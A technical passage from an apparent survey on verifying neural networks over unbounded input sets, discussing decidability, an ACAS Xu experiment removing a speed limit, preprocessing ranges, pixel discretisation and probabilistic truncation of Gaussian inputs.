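σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(x + 1) = ln x.

With logarithms, sums can express products, which gives enough arithmetic to encode Tarski's problem. The proof needs the fourth function, which is rare in practice. For networks with only the other three, a solution to Tarski's problem would suffice, but nobody has shown that it is necessary.

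Bounding the exponential's argument does not remove the difficulty. The proof uses the function exp(1/(1 + x²)), which evaluates the exponential only at arguments between 0 and 1. Macintyre and Wilkie had shown that an algorithm for arithmetic with this restricted function would already solve Tarski's problem.

Bounds do make an approximate decision possible. Gao, Avigad and Clarke introduced δ-complete decision procedures in 2012. Such a procedure returns either "unsatisfiable", which is always correct, or "δ-satisfiable", which means the query has a solution if every constraint is loosened by δ. It may raise a false alarm, but it never misses a violation. The guarantee requires each variable to range over a bounded interval. A program can cover a bounded box with finitely many cells, each so small that the functions vary by less than δ on it, but an unbounded set may need infinitely many.

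The query σ(x) ≥ 1 has no solution, but if x is unbounded, σ(x) ≥ 1 − δ has one for every positive δ (for δ = 0.001, any x above about 6.9). A solver may therefore answer "δ-satisfiable" however small δ is. On [−5, 5] the sigmoid stays below 0.9934, so the solver must answer "unsatisfiable" for any δ below 0.006.

*Verisig* (2018) applies this idea to sigmoid networks by rewriting them as hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches, and concludes that reachability is δ-decidable. It also proves exact decidability for networks with one hidden layer, under mild conditions on their parameters.

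Isac and colleagues cite a related result, that reachability up to an error ε is NP-complete for activation functions whose slope has an upper limit. The result assumes inputs in [0, 1]ᵐ, which they justify by saying that inputs can be normalised first. This works for any bounded box but not for an unbounded range, because rescaling a half-line gives another half-line.

Periodic functions pose a greater risk to decidability. Isac and colleagues note that arithmetic with the exponential, the sine and the constants π and log 2 is undecidable. The sine lets such a system express statements about whole numbers because its zeros are evenly spaced along the entire real line, whereas a bounded interval contains only finitely many of them. This doesn't prove that verifying networks with sine activations is undecidable, since networks lack general multiplication, but it leaves no reason to expect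 that adding or dropping input bounds won't affect decidability.

For many sigmoid networks, one can replace an unbounded input set with a bounded set of first-layer outputs. If the inputs are unrestricted and the rows of the first weight matrix are linearly independent, the first layer's pre-activations take every combination of real values, so the layer's outputs fill the open unit cube. A δ-complete procedure can then start from the closed cube and analyse the remaining layers. The rows are usually linearly independent in a network with 784 inputs and 100 first-layer neurons, but they cannot be if there are more first-layer neurons than inputs.

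## An experiment with one input bound removed

To measure the effect of removing an input bound, Antal and colleagues analysed a standard safety property on a set of networks for aircraft collision avoidance. They ran the analysis first with the usual upper limit on the aircraft's speed, then without it.

### ACAS Xu and its fourth property

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that advises an unmanned aircraft whether to turn, and how sharply, when another aircraft (the intruder) is nearby. Its developers first stored this advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB. Memory on certified avionics hardware is scarce, so they trained neural networks that replace the table and need less than 3 MB. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten properties for these networks and tested them with an SMT-based solver.

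There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. For example, N2,4 is used when the previous advisory was the second (weak left) and the time is the fourth value (10 seconds). Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, 300 in total. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the intruder's direction, the intruder's heading, the aircraft's own speed and the intruder's speed. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

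Property 4 requires that the network not output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and flying away, but more slowly than the aircraft behind it. In the original wording, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, with a heading of 0 and a speed of 700 to 800 feet per second. The aircraft's own speed is at least 1,000 feet per second, with no upper limit.

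In practice, the limit comes from the input ranges stored with each network. The main text of the article by Antal and colleagues doesn't give its value. Several other properties in *Reluplex* limit speed to 1,200 feet per second (about 1,300 km/h), so that is probably the stored maximum, and the examples below assume it. Without the limit, the input set has a single ray, along which the own speed grows and the other four inputs stay fixed.

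### Results for 13 networks

Antal and colleagues ran the exact analysis on eight threads and the relaxed analysis on one. In the table, "fails" means the exact output set contains unsafe outputs. "Unproved" means the relaxed set contains unsafe outputs, possibly only because the relaxation is loose.

| Network | Exact, with limit | Exact, no limit | Relaxed, with limit | Relaxed, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
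| N1,2 | proved: 13,143 stars, 183 s | proved: 55,061 stars, 958 s | unproved, 17 s | unproved, 447 s |
| N1,3 | proved: 9,837 stars, 143 s | fails: 95,003 stars, 1,530 s | unproved, 18 s | over 30 minutes |
| N1,7 | fails: 642 stars, 5 s | fails: 1,821 stars, 23 s | unproved, 1 s | unproved, 284 s |
| N2,4 | proved: 913 stars, 12 s | proved: 16,687 stars, 190 s | proved, 8 s | unproved, 624 s |
| N2,7 | proved: 555 stars, 5 s | fails: 2,282 stars, 35 s | proved, 4 s | unproved, 1,673 s |
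| N3,5 | proved: 3,630 stars, 49 s | proved: 6,444 stars, 102 s | proved, 23 s | unproved, 473 s |
| N3,6 | proved: 1,495 stars, 29 s | proved: 7,266 stars, 163 s | proved, 12 s | over 30 minutes |
| **Proved, all 13** | **12** | **7** | **7** | **0 (4 timeouts)** |

Removing the limit multiplied the number of stars by between 1.8 (N3,5) and 18 (N2,4). The exact runs for all 13 networks together took about 12 minutes with the limit and 74 minutes without it.

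### Five networks that fail above the limit

Exact analysis is complete, so if it finds unsafe outputs, the property is false. N1,3, N1,6, N2,7, N2,8 and N3,2 satisfy property 4 with the speed limit but violate it when the limit is removed. Since the analysis had proved them safe up to the limit, the violations must occur at higher speeds. The results for these five networks therefore changed because the query covered more inputs, not because the exact method lost precision.

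N1,7 violates property 4 even with the limit, but this doesn't contradict the original results, because Katz and colleagues stated the property for only 42 of the networks. They left out N1,7 and the two other networks used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft are at least 60 seconds from losing vertical separation. "Clear of conflict" may well be acceptable advice when that much time remains.

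The five new failures are harder to reconcile with *Reluplex*, which reports that property 4 holds on all 42 networks, including these five. Running the property exactly as printed should have exposed the violations. Most likely, the experiments used the stored speed limit even though the printed property omits it. The algorithm didn't require that limit, because it accepts infinite ones. In the paper's worked example, every hidden neuron's pre-activation starts with the range (−∞, ∞).

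A numerical error in one of the two programs is also possible. *Reluplex* uses floating-point arithmetic and says that its safeguards don't guarantee soundness. Antal and colleagues tested their own code by running a second, more general version of the exact algorithm on all 45 networks with two properties. The two versions agreed on every verdict and star count, but those 90 runs used bounded inputs. Evaluating each of the five networks at a single violating input would resolve the disagreement.

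It would also be useful to know how far above the limit the failures begin. At very high speeds, each score changes at a constant rate. As shown earlier, these rates are the network's outputs at (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), the direction in which only own speed grows, after all biases are removed. If "clear of conflict" has the lowest rate of the five, it eventually has the lowest score, and the property fails at every sufficiently high speed. If another score has a lower rate, any violations lie within a finite range of speeds.

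### Why relaxed analysis proved nothing

Without the limit, relaxed analysis lost all seven of its proofs, but three were for networks (N1,6, N2,7 and N3,2) that then violate the property, so no sound method could have proved them safe. The other four networks are still safe, but the relaxed output set became too large on N2,4 and N3,5, and the program ran out of time on N2,6 and N3,6. A fairer comparison counts only the cases in which the property holds. Relaxed analysis proved 7 of 12 with the limit and none of 7 without it.

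A hypothetical first-layer neuron, not taken from ACAS Xu, illustrates how a missing input bound loosens the analysis. It computes v/100 − 13 from the own speed v and then applies ReLU. When v is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the pre-activation is between −3 and −1, so the neuron is always inactive. Exact analysis then needs no case split for this neuron, and relaxed analysis can use its exact output of 0 instead of an over-approximation.

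Without the limit, the pre-activation ranges over [−3, ∞). Exact analysis now splits the input set at v = 1,300. Relaxed analysis encloses the neuron using the rule for an infinite upper limit, which allows outputs up to v/100 − 10. At v = 1,200 it allows an output as large as 2, although the true output is 0. The relaxation is therefore looser even within the old speed range, where it used to be exact. Splitting the input set at v = 1,200 and analysing the two parts separately would at least recover the seven old proofs for the lower part.

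A very large finite limit would hardly help. With v at most one million feet per second, the enclosure still allows an output of 1.9994 at v = 1,200, and exact analysis still splits at 1,300. In general, once a finite limit is high enough to include part of every piece of the input set, exact analysis produces as many stars as with no limit. Antal and colleagues compared a narrow range of speeds with an infinite one and didn't test a very wide finite range, so their experiment can't show how much such a range would have worsened the results.

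The relaxed star starts with five variables and gains one for every neuron it has to enclose, so its variable count shows how many neurons became uncertain. On N3,5 the final count was 82 with the limit and 238 without, which means the number of enclosed neurons rose from 77 to 233 out of 300. Without the limit, the analysis enclosed every neuron from the fourth layer on. The looseness compounds because errors from earlier layers widen the ranges of later neurons until these include zero as well.

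Antal and colleagues attribute the looseness to the new variables, all of which they describe as unbounded. The earlier argument about one missing bound showed that only the variables for neurons whose pre-activation grows along the ray are unbounded, and even for those the relaxed set grows at the correct rate. The proof fails because of the error accumulated at finite speeds.

The paper also concludes that exact analysis is more efficient for unbounded inputs. Exact analysis took less wall-clock time on 12 of the 13 networks, but it ran on eight threads and relaxed analysis ran on one. If all eight were busy throughout, exact analysis used more processor time on six of the nine networks where relaxed analysis finished. The stronger argument for exact analysis is that it reached a verdict on every network.

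### How many stars stay unbounded

Antal and colleagues explain the difference between the methods by saying that a split leaves only one unbounded star, whereas the single star of the relaxed analysis is always unbounded. The half-strip example showed that a split can leave more than one, but their explanation fits property 4 because there is only one ray and a trained neuron's pre-activation will almost always change along it. When it does, only one of the 55,061 pieces of the input set produced by the analysis of N1,2 is unbounded.

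The extra work therefore comes almost entirely from bounded pieces. As the speed rises beyond 1,200, more neurons switch on or off, and each switch can divide the set again.

The explanation fails if a neuron's pre-activation is constant along the ray. In the first layer, this happens if the neuron's weight on the own-speed input is exactly zero, for instance after pruning (setting small weights to zero to save computation). It can also happen deeper in the network if every neuron in some layer is inactive far out along the ray. All later values are then constant there, and later splits can leave the ray in both parts.

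Other ACAS Xu properties have input sets that are unbounded in more than one direction. Property 3 requires an own speed of at least 980 and an intruder speed of at least 960, with no upper limit on either. A neuron that compares the two speeds can divide that set into two unbounded parts. Properties 1 and 2 set no upper limit on the distance or the own speed and no lower limit on the intruder's speed. In a relaxed analysis of any of these three properties without the stored ranges, some neurons could have an infinite range in both directions and therefore no upper constraint. Antal and colleagues removed a limit only from property 4, so they didn't test this harder case.

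### The thermostat

Their other test with an unbounded input uses a much smaller network, which controls a heater to keep a room between 17 and 23 °C. Its inputs are the temperature and the heater's current state. The network has two hidden layers of ten ReLUs each, followed by a unit step neuron that outputs 15 to turn the heater on or 0 to turn it off. The property requires the controller to turn the heater on if it is off and the temperature is at most 17 °C. The temperature has no lower limit.

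Both methods proved this. Exact analysis took 77 milliseconds and produced 14 stars. Relaxed analysis took 111 milliseconds, and its star grew from two variables to 13.

The property is easier to prove than property 4 because of the step at the output. In Masara's description of the network, the step switches at 7.5, so the proof only has to show that the value entering it never drops below 7.5. The relaxed analysis doesn't need to find an upper bound for that value. The network also has only 20 hidden neurons in two layers, so errors accumulate less.

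The thermostat result shows that relaxed analysis can succeed on an unbounded set, but not how the missing lower limit affected the analysis. The article reports no run of the 17 °C property with a lower limit added. The bounded thermostat property mentioned earlier, which the network violates, doesn't isolate the effect of the limit because the two properties also differ in other ways.

### The size of the sample

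The 13 ACAS Xu networks are too similar to support a general success rate for either method. They have the same architecture and approximate the same lookup table, and none handles a previous advisory to turn strongly. The comparison also covers only one property and one program. The zero in the table's last column therefore doesn't mean that relaxed analysis always fails on deep networks with an unbounded input.

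Antal and colleagues propose counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) as a remedy. It starts with a coarse analysis and checks any apparent violation against the real network. If the violation is false, it refines the analysis where it was too loose and tries again. *Verification of FNN with Piecewise Linear Activation Functions Using CEGAR* (Link, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from the same group, presents a complete verification method of this kind. A good test would be the seven networks that exact analysis, but not relaxed analysis, proved safe without the speed limit.

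## The argument that real inputs are finite, premise by premise

Aircraft speeds are finite, so limiting the speed inputs to ACAS Xu seems harmless. Most bounded input sets rest on the same assumption that real inputs are finite, but papers rarely state it. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) introduces the bound in passing ("We first bound the input domain"), and Zhang and colleagues appeal to common practice. In *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), Xu, Vaughan and colleagues present an algorithm that walks from each linear region of a network to its neighbours. They promise full verification "on a bounded domain" without explaining the bound. The algorithm would terminate without it, because a ReLU network has finitely many linear regions. The bound only saves work by reducing the number of regions to visit. In one of their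 examples, 20 hidden neurons divide the square [−1, 1]² into 91 regions, while 20 lines can divide the whole plane into at most 211.

An explicit defence appears in *A Metric Topology of Deep Learning for Data Classification* (2025), which is about deep-learning theory rather than verification. It assumes that all inputs lie in a ball of finite radius and calls this valid "since practical data samples are of finite power". Adapted to verification, the argument runs as follows:

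1. Every input the network can receive lies in a known finite range.
2. The safety claim concerns only such inputs.
3. Preprocessing keeps the range finite.
4. So intersecting the input polyhedron with that range loses nothing.

If the premises hold, it is sound to intersect the query's polyhedron P with a box B that contains the input domain D. The property only has to hold for inputs in P ∩ D, and P ∩ B contains all of them, so proving it on P ∩ B is enough. But each premise can fail, and the claim that the intersection "loses nothing" leaves out false alarms from points of B that are not in D.

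### A known range for every input

Even if every data sample is finite, the samples need not have a common limit. Every whole number is finite, yet there is no largest one. A verifier needs a single number, fixed in advance, that no input will exceed. A cap on power would provide that number. Power is the average of the squared values, so if a recording of n values has power at most p, no value can exceed √(np). For one second of audio with 16,000 samples and a cap of 1, that limit is about 126. However, someone has to choose the cap, since it can't be derived from the fact that power is finite.

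Eight-bit images are the strongest case because the file format sets the limit. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), a paper on attacking image classifiers, notes that each pixel of a valid image must be a whole number from 0 to 255. This holds whatever the scene and whoever edited the file, provided that the file really is 8-bit, which can be confirmed by checking the file type. A 16-bit image stores values up to 65,535, so a program that divides every pixel by 255, expecting results between 0 and 1, turns the maximum value into 257.

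Text inputs are bounded for a similar reason. A language model breaks text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and looks up a vector for each token in a table. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each position can have only 50,000 possible vectors, and the smallest and largest entries in each column of the table give the range of the corresponding coordinate. If the model also limits the number of tokens it accepts, its set of possible inputs is finite.

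It is less clear which range to use for a sensor. A datasheet may give a rated range of −40 to 85 °C, but the manufacturer promises only that readings within it are accurate. If the sensor sends 16-bit signed codes in steps of 1/128 °C, it can report anything from −256 to just under 256 °C, and a broken wire may well produce an extreme value. Only the code range bounds what the network can receive. A proof over that range also covers sensor faults, but the analysis may fail because of the network's behaviour at 250 °C, a temperature the room will never reach.

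A floating-point input may not be a finite number, because the format has codes for plus and minus infinity and for NaN ("not a number"). Given x = ∞, the clamping network calculates ∞ − ∞ and returns NaN instead of 1. A NaN input satisfies no inequality, so it belongs to no polyhedron, and a proof about a polyhedron of inputs doesn't cover it. An 8-bit pixel has no code for infinity or NaN.

The premise is weakest when the range comes from the training data. Suppose an analyst sets a feature's limits to its smallest and largest values in 999 training examples. A new example from the same source falls outside those limits with probability 2/1,000, because each of the 1,000 examples, including the new one, is equally likely to have the largest value and equally likely to have the smallest (ignoring ties). With 100 independent features, the chance that at least one falls outside its limits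 is about 18 per cent.

Huchette and colleagues discuss a tighter choice, the convex hull of the training data. This is reasonable when an optimiser is searching for the input with the best predicted outcome, because it keeps the search near the training data. But the hull isn't a physical limit. If there are fewer training examples than input dimensions, the hull has zero volume, so it excludes practically every new input. And some quantities, such as waiting times or Gaussian noise, have no largest possible value.

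### The inputs a claim covers

Five ACAS Xu networks satisfied property 4 with a speed limit and violated it without one, so adding the limit changed the claim. The best reply is that nobody needs the claim without the limit if the aircraft can't exceed it. That reply is fair as long as the limit appears in the stated result, for example "for own speeds up to 1,200 feet per second". Anyone who installs the network on a faster aircraft can then see that the proof no longer applies.

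Queries with unbounded inputs do seem to be rare. Antal and Masara extended star-set analysis to unbounded inputs in 2023, but only in theory. Their program didn't support such inputs, and none of their benchmarks had any. But this is weak evidence that nobody needs such queries, because people have little reason to write queries that their tools can't answer.

Claims about local robustness don't need a finite input domain, whether the inputs are pixels, prices or waiting times, because the ball around the given input is bounded by definition. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* also takes such a ball as its first input set. A known range can still make the set smaller. For example, a pixel of 250 with a radius of 8 could reach 258, but the set can stop at 255 because no 8-bit image contains higher values.

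Some ways of measuring a perturbation do not bound the input set. The L₀ distance counts how many inputs change and ignores the size of the changes. If an attacker may change one pixel by any amount, the input set is unbounded unless the pixel's range is finite. Justifying a bounded input set for one-pixel attacks therefore requires the argument from finite ranges.

General linear constraints don't guarantee boundedness either. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) describes perturbed images with a star set whose centre and generators are images. In its first example, one pixel of a 4-by-4 image changes by between −2 and 2, which gives a bounded set. But the method allows any linear constraints on the coefficients, and a constraint such as "the second pixel increases at least as much as the first" lets both grow without limit.

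Finite coefficient ranges also save them time. They estimate that computing the exact range of every value in a 224 × 224 × 32 array would take about 10 hours, at 0.01 seconds per linear program. So they first quickly estimate each range from the coefficients' ranges, and solve linear programs only where that estimate isn't enough. If a coefficient has no limit, the estimated range is infinite for every value that depends on it.

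### From the file to the first layer

Most image preprocessing is shifting and scaling. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) lists three normalisations for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The table adds a fourth common one, which subtracts a channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation.

| Normalised value of pixel i | Range |
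|---|---|
| i/255 − 0.5 | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| 2i/255 − 1 | [−1, 1] |
| i − m, where m is the mean pixel value | [−m, 255 − m] |
| (i/255 − 0.485)/0.229 (red) | about [−2.12, 2.25] |
| (i/255 − 0.456)/0.224 (green) | about [−2.04, 2.43] |
| (i/255 − 0.406)/0.225 (blue) | about [−1.80, 2.64] |

An affine map sends bounded sets to bounded sets. If each |xⱼ| is at most rⱼ, then |w·x + b| is at most Σ|wⱼ|rⱼ + |b|. ReLU never increases a number's absolute value, so every layer of a ReLU network also sends bounded sets to bounded sets.

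Whether the computed enclosure is bounded needs a separate argument. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) proves that its enclosures stay bounded if the weight matrices have full rank. But the method then discards one of any two nearly parallel facet directions to limit the number of facets, and this can make the enclosure unbounded. For example, facets with directions (1, 0), (−1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1) enclose a thin triangle. The last two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.98, and discarding either one leaves an unbounded wedge.

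Dividing by a standard deviation is safe only if it isn't close to zero. Batch normalisation, as Tran and colleagues describe it, computes (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε), where μ and σ² are the mean and variance over the training set and ε prevents division by zero. Suppose a program applies this formula to each pixel separately, and one corner pixel is black in every training image. Its variance is 0, and with the common choice ε = 10⁻⁵ the formula multiplies its value by 316. A white pixel (255) in that corner then becomes about 80,600, so the range is still finite but enormous.

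Some programs divide by the standard deviation of the image itself. The results stay bounded even when a nearly uniform image has a standard deviation close to zero, because its pixels are also close to their mean. In an image with n pixels, no standardised value can exceed √(n − 1) in magnitude, or about 28 for 784 pixels. The standardised values sum to 0 and their squares sum to n. If one value is z, the others sum to −z, so their squares sum to at least z²/(n − 1). Therefore z² + z²/(n − 1) ≤ n, which gives z² ≤ n − 1. The only exception is a perfectly uniform image, for which the program computes 0/0. Because the division isn't an affine map, an analysis that starts after it has to enclose the standardised images in some simpler set, such as the box [−28, 28]⁷⁸⁴.

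A logarithm can turn a bounded range into an unbounded one. For 0 < x ≤ 1, log x has no lower bound. The interval is bounded but not compact, because it excludes 0. *A Metric Topology of Deep Learning for Data Classification* defines its input domain as an open ball, then treats it as closed without loss of generality. This is harmless for a network that is continuous everywhere, but it would be a mistake for a logarithm at the edge of its domain. The standard remedy is to add a small constant to the input. For x ≥ 0, ln(x + 10⁻¹⁰) never falls below about −23.

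Resizing an image can also push values outside the original range. Bicubic interpolation computes new pixels as weighted sums of their neighbours, and some of the weights are negative. In a common version, the weights halfway between two pixels in a row are −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. Pixels between 0 and 255 can therefore produce results from about −32 to 287, unless the program clips the results. Without clipping, an analysis that assumes a range of 0 to 255 after resizing leaves out inputs that the network can receive.

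### Grid points, boxes and simplices

Even when all the premises hold, the box can contain violations that no real input produces. Consider a network whose only input x is an 8-bit pixel:

y = ReLU(x − 127) − 2ReLU(x − 127.5) + ReLU(x − 128).

Up to 127, all three terms are 0. From 127 to 127.5 the output rises to 0.5, then it falls back to 0 at 128, and above 128 the terms cancel. The output is therefore 0 at all 256 pixel values but 0.5 at 127.5. The property "the output is at most 0.1" holds for every 8-bit input but fails on the box [0, 255]. An exact analysis of the box correctly reports a violation, but the violation is a false alarm for anyone concerned only with 8-bit images.

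Every point in the box is within half a grey level of an image in each coordinate. If changing every pixel by at most t changes the output by at most Lt, then the maximum over the box exceeds the maximum over the images by at most L/2. The example reaches this bound, with L = 1. If the output is a convex function of the input, the two maxima are equal, because a convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner, and every corner is an image whose pixels are all 0 or 255.

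Bu and colleagues studied the problem for adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that a classifier mislabels. Of the 35 methods they analysed, 34 search among real-valued images. Five of these, including Planet and MIPVerify, are verifiers whose developers describe them as complete, but they are incomplete for 8-bit images. In tests on small samples of handwritten digits, converting the results to whole pixel values reduced Planet's success rate from 100 to 46 per cent and MIPVerify's from 42 to 0 per cent. The tools ran on different networks with different settings, so these numbers don't show which is better.

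Rounding matters most when the alteration is small. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* presents attacks that look for very small changes. According to the paper, rounding should "slightly degrade" the results, which are repaired where necessary by changing one pixel at a time. When Bu and colleagues ran one of these attacks on ImageNet, converting to whole pixel values reduced its success rate from 100 to 10 per cent. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, makes much larger changes, and its success rate on handwritten digits barely fell, from 98.61 to 98.58 per cent.

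If a counterexample disappears after rounding, the network still isn't proved safe, because some other image in the box may violate the property. A mixed-integer solver can determine whether one does if it treats each pixel as an integer variable, though this adds hundreds of integer variables to an already hard problem. Splitting the range between whole numbers is sometimes enough. In the example, the output is 0 throughout both [0, 127] and [128, 255], so a single split between 127 and 128 removes the false alarm.

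For local robustness, rounding the radius down to a whole number of grey levels closes part of the gap. A radius of 0.3, with pixels scaled between 0 and 1, corresponds to 76.5 grey levels. Two 8-bit pixels can't differ by half a grey level, so a radius of 76/255 covers the same images with a smaller box. When Bu and colleagues used this value for the fast gradient sign method, the method's remaining loss disappeared. All these remedies assume that the network receives the original pixels. If the program resizes images without rounding, fractional values such as 127.5 can be real inputs.

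The box is much worse for categorical data. One-hot encoding, which is common, represents the four DNA letters as (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. The convex hull of these four points is a simplex, the set of non-negative vectors whose entries add up to 1. For DNA sequences of a fixed length, the convex hull is a product of simplices, one for each position. Huchette and colleagues also describe this input domain.

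Simplices are as easy to use as boxes. *DRIP* (2022), which analyses neural-network controllers, notes that the minimum of a linear function over a simplex is its smallest coefficient (plus any constant). Over the box [0, 1]⁴, the minimum is the sum of the negative coefficients. Suppose a neuron's weights for the four letters are 1, −2, 3 and −1. One letter contributes between −2 and 3. The simplex gives exactly this range, but the box gives [−3, 4].

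The difference between the simplex and box bounds grows with the number of categories. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, half with weight 1 and half with weight −1, the simplex gives [−1, 1] and the box gives [−25,000, 25,000]. Both bounds are sound, but the box's is too loose to be useful. The simplex can also cause false alarms, because it contains mixtures, such as half of one token and half of another, that no text can produce.

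The intersection can also be wrong if the units don't match. Suppose a query requires the first pixel to be at least 100, measured in grey levels, and the analyst adds the normalised range [−2.12, 2.25]. The resulting set is empty, so a verifier will report that the network is safe. The analyst can catch this mistake by testing whether the final set contains at least one known valid input.

### Bounds that exist and bounds that help

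The argument from finite ranges shows at most that a bound exists. *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) shows how little that can be worth. The paper proves that its certification algorithm, LipVor, stops after finitely many steps on any compact domain, since such a domain fits inside a box. The number of steps is at most

(2(aL + ε)/(√π ε))ⁿ · Γ(n/2 + 1),

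where n is the number of inputs, a is the longest side of the box, L limits how fast the function in question can change, ε is a margin and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For n = 5, a = 1, L = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is about 64 billion. Doubling the side of the box raises it to about 2 trillion. With 784 inputs, doubling the side can multiply it by almost 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶. The algorithm may stop much sooner, but the proof doesn't promise it.

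Yang and colleagues write that the error of relaxed analysis grows exponentially as the input domain grows. This is too strong for a fixed ReLU network, since even interval arithmetic gives an output range at most a constant times as wide as the input box. That constant, however, can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

Whether an input range is narrow enough depends on how many neurons have a pre-activation range that includes both positive and negative values. The width of the input range alone doesn't show this, because it changes with the scale of the inputs. For example, [−0.5, 0.5] and [0, 255] describe the same images. Converting a network from one scale to the other changes the first-layer weights by a factor of 255 but leaves every pre-activation range the same.

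A first-layer neuron with 784 inputs between 0 and 1, no bias, and weights of 0.05 and −0.05 in equal numbers has a pre-activation that ranges from −19.6 to 19.6 over all images. A relaxed analysis therefore has to enclose ReLU in the loosest kind of triangle, one with equal limits on both sides of zero. If the pre-activation for a single image is 3 and each pixel can change by at most 0.01, the range shrinks to between about 2.6 and 3.4, where ReLU is linear and needs no enclosure. In this case the small perturbation radius makes the relaxation precise, and the limits on pixel values contribute almost nothing.

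## Inputs that have no natural bound

No file format limits an income, the position of a drifting boat or Gaussian noise. An analyst who needs a finite range for such an input has to choose one, and how useful the proof is depends on where the range came from.

### Incomes and transactions

Sometimes the surrounding system enforces a limit. If a bank rejects card payments above $10,000 before its fraud detector sees them, a proof over the range from $0 to $10,000 covers every payment the network can receive. Recording values coarsely can also make the set of possible inputs finite. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) introduces a benchmark based on US census records in which four input variables have 38,000 possible combinations of values, few enough for a program to try them all, while eight variables have 2.4 billion.

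Without such a limit, an analyst can set the bound at the largest value in the data plus a margin. How much the margin helps depends on the distribution's tail. The largest of 999 observations typically lies near the point that a new observation exceeds with probability 0.0007. For a standard Gaussian that point is 3.2, and doubling it reduces the probability to about 10⁻¹⁰. Transaction sizes can be crudely modeled by a heavy-tailed distribution with P(X > t) = t⁻² for t ≥ 1. Doubling any limit then divides the probability by only four, so 0.0007 becomes 0.00017. An analyst who doesn't know the tail can claim only that the property holds for transactions up to the stated size, with no estimate of how often larger ones occur.

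A large data set can be used to estimate how often new transactions will exceed the limit. Suppose the limit is the largest of N independent observations. More than a fraction δ of the distribution can lie above it only if all N observations fell below the top fraction δ, which has probability (1 − δ)ᴺ, or about e^(−δN). Setting this to 0.05 gives δ ≈ 3/N. Three million records therefore give 95 per cent confidence that at most one new transaction in a million will exceed the limit. This assumes that new transactions follow the same distribution as the old ones, which will eventually stop being true because of inflation alone.

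### States that drift

Physical laws tend to give limits that are one-sided or loose. Absolute zero, for example, supplies the lower limit missing from the thermostat query, but −273.15 °C is far below any realistic room temperature. The quantity's maximum rate of change often gives a better limit. If a sensor's error grows by at most 0.1 °C a year and a technician recalibrates it every five years, widening the input range by 0.5 °C on each side covers the error. If a recalibration is missed, the error can exceed that margin and the claim is no longer guaranteed.

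When a network controls the state, its outputs help determine its later inputs. Suppose the next state is 0.9x + u, where x is the current state and u is the network's output, which a program clips to [−1, 1]. If x lies in [−10, 10], the next state has size at most 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10, so the state never leaves that interval, whatever the network computes. If the factor is 1 instead of 0.9, as when u is a change in position, no such interval exists. The range can grow by 1 on each side at every step, so a proof has to be for a stated number of steps. *Reach-SDP* (2020) analyses linear systems with this kind of clipping, starting from a given set of initial states.

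With Gaussian disturbances, a bound on the state also needs a time limit, because over enough steps the state will almost certainly leave any bounded interval. Suppose the system with factor 0.9 also receives a standard Gaussian disturbance at each step. A state that starts in [−70, 70] stays there as long as no disturbance exceeds 6 in size, since 0.9 × 70 + 1 + 6 = 70. Each disturbance exceeds 6 in size with probability 2×10⁻⁹, so the state stays in the interval for a million steps with probability at least 99.8 per cent.

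For some random systems, a claim about all future time can be proved without bounding the state. Suppose a level x falls by 1 with probability 2/3 and rises by 1 with probability 1/3 at each step, and let V(x) = 2^(x−10). The expected value of V after one step is (2/3)(V/2) + (1/3)(2V) = V. A non-negative function whose expected value never rises is called a supermartingale, and the chance that it ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value. V reaches 1 when the level reaches 10, so a level that starts at 0 ever gets there with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent, even though the level has no lower bound. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) trains a neural network to serve as V, making the network the certificate rather than the system under test, and then uses an SMT solver to check the condition over every possible state.

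### Truncating Gaussian inputs

Let the inputs X₁ to Xₙ be independent standard Gaussians, and let q be the probability that one of them falls outside [−k, k]. The box [−k, k]ⁿ then has probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and the probability outside it is at most nq. (This last bound doesn't require independence.)

| k | Outside, 1 input | Outside, 10 inputs | Outside, 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27% | 2.7% | 88% |
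| 4 | 6.3×10⁻⁵ | 6.3×10⁻⁴ | 4.8% |
| 5 | 5.7×10⁻⁷ | 5.7×10⁻⁶ | 4.5×10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 2.0×10⁻⁹ | 2.0×10⁻⁸ | 1.5×10⁻⁶ |

Three standard deviations either side of the mean is a common range for a single measurement, but with 784 independent Gaussian inputs it captures only 12 per cent of the distribution. A moderately wider range captures nearly all of it. Each input falls outside k standard deviations with probability at most e^(−k²/2), so for n inputs, setting k = √(2 ln(n/δ)) leaves out at most a fraction δ of the distribution. For n = 784, this gives k = 6.4 for δ = 10⁻⁶ and k = 8.3 for δ = 10⁻¹².

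To turn an analysis of the box B into a claim about all inputs, divide the unsafe event into two parts:

P(unsafe) = P(unsafe and X in B) + P(unsafe and X outside B) ≤ P(unsafe and X in B) + P(X outside B).

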